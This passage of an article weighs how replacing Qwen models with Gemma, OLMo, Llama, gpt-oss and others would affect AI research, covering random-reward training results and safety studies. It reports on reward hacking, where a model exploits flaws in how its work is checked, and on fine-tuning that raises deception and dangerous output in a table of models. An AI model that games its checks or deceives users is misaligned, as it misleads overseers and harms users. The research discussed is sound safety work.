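- The model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards may have helped it recall memorised answers.
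- Stronger models may suffer less from random rewards because fewer of their answers are wrong, so chance rewards fewer mistakes.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the main contrast between Qwen and Llama, but also found that Qwen's base models scored much worse on questions in the official chat format. Qwen's measured starting accuracy was therefore probably too low, and part of its apparent improvement may have come from learning the format.

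Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that the effect is special to Qwen-Math. They calculated that clipping is too weak to explain the effect, and they found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. The Llama result is more useful because Alibaba makes both QwQ and Qwen-Math. One author works for Alibaba's research arm in the United States, though nothing suggests that this affected the result.

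A later experiment on OLMo gives a better idea of what might be going on. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, publishes copies of OLMo saved throughout its training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took one copy from the end of the main training phase and another from shortly afterwards, when Ai2 had begun using more carefully chosen text. They trained both copies on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, and repeated this 16 times for each set of answers:

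| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more in both cases, even though the answers and rewards were identical. The problems were newly generated, so it could not have memorised them. The gains varied widely between runs. The best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gains were smaller. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's response to random rewards depends on how far its training has gone, not only on which company made it.

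All of this concerns mathematics, but safety researchers use the same kind of training to study *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A laboratory that had to switch from Qwen to Llama might mistake this difference between models for evidence that reward hacking is less of a danger than it had thought.

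### Do safety findings transfer?

The best comparison for emergent misalignment comes from Domingues and colleagues. They scored how much fine-tuning increased eight kinds of bad behaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. The table gives their overall score and two of the eight, for seven of their models:

| Model | Overall | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
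| Ministral-3-14B (Mistral) | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B (Google) | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Gemma-3-12B is a good substitute for Qwen3-8B by overall score, but its deception score rose more than Qwen's and its score for dangerous content rose only half as much. Researchers could probably use either model to study whether bad training makes models deceptive, but their conclusions about dangerous instructions might depend on which one they used.

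The differences within the Qwen family are just as large. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after fine-tuning, so a researcher who moved to it from Qwen3-8B would lose the effect, even though Alibaba makes both models. This may be because the fine-tuning altered the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, as the other 48 use a different design. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

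Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code reliably misaligned only two of their open models, both Chinese, but reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that they trained on it. A team limited to American open models could therefore study emergent misalignment with medical data. The experiment would be somewhat different, because bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm. Only seven of the 12 models also became less truthful.

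Such a team could help settle whether the two Chinese models stood out in the code experiment because of their size or because of who made them. It could test the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test. If insecure code reliably misaligned that model too, size would be the better explanation.

### The main substitutes

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a reasonable replacement for R1 in studies of written reasoning, because users can read all of its reasoning. It is a poor choice for comparisons like Giordani's, because OpenAI hasn't published a base version. It may also be too safe for some experiments. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that the 20-billion-weight version resisted attacks better than any other open model it tested. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, that version was slightly better aligned after training on insecure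 code than after training on secure code. Few researchers have used gpt-oss, so there are few earlier results to compare with. In Dunivin's count for the first half of 2026, it appeared in 0.7% of papers that used one model family and 6.4% of those that used several.

Gemma is probably the easiest replacement for the small Qwen models. It comes in similar sizes, and Google publishes tools for interpreting its internal activity. Gemma's licence may be an obstacle for a team that wants to publish a misaligned copy.

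OLMo is better than Qwen for studying how a behaviour develops during training. Mao and colleagues needed copies of the model saved at particular points in training, and they needed to know what data Ai2 was using at those points. Alibaba doesn't publish a comparable record for Qwen. However, OLMo models are smaller than the largest Chinese ones, so they can't replace DeepSeek-V3.1 in research on very large models.

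The American company Nvidia made its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on answers from R1. They would clearly be derivatives under section 1651, and a Texas university might already regard them as Alibaba products. Other Nemotron models have different origins, so a researcher has to check the one she plans to use. OLMo raises a milder version of the same problem, because Ai2 used text from Qwen models to train the assistant versions of OLMo 3. The Senate's definition leaves unclear whether this makes Qwen a "material part" of those versions.

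Beam, from the American start-up Reflection AI, is the hardest to judge because none of the comparisons described here included it. According to MeriTalk, the Energy Department chose the company in May 2026 as a partner for its Genesis Mission, a programme for scientific research with AI. That suggests official support for an American alternative, but it does not show how well Beam would reproduce findings from Qwen.

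Closed American models are an even weaker substitute, because researchers can't inspect the weights and may suddenly lose access, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026.

### Could forced variety make research better?

Losing Qwen would arguably do the field some good. Researchers had grown used to testing new training methods on Qwen2.5-Math alone, and Shao and colleagues showed how badly that could mislead them. A ban would force some laboratories to use other models. People might then learn more from their results about language models in general and less about one company's product. Some laboratories would also discover advantages they had overlooked, such as OLMo's published training history.

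A ban removes one model family without adding another. A laboratory with time to test only one model would probably replace Qwen with Gemma, and after a few years the field might know a lot about Gemma's peculiarities rather than Qwen's. Researchers are also starting to use more model families without being forced to. Dunivin found that the share of papers using a single model family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026.

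Shao and colleagues also needed Qwen for their discovery, because they could show that its response to random rewards was unusual only by running the same training on Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Without Qwen, the field would have avoided that mistake but had one fewer model family to use in detecting later ones.

Funders and conference reviewers could get most of the benefit by asking for results on at least two unrelated model families and allowing for the extra computing costs. Researchers could then keep Qwen as one of the two.
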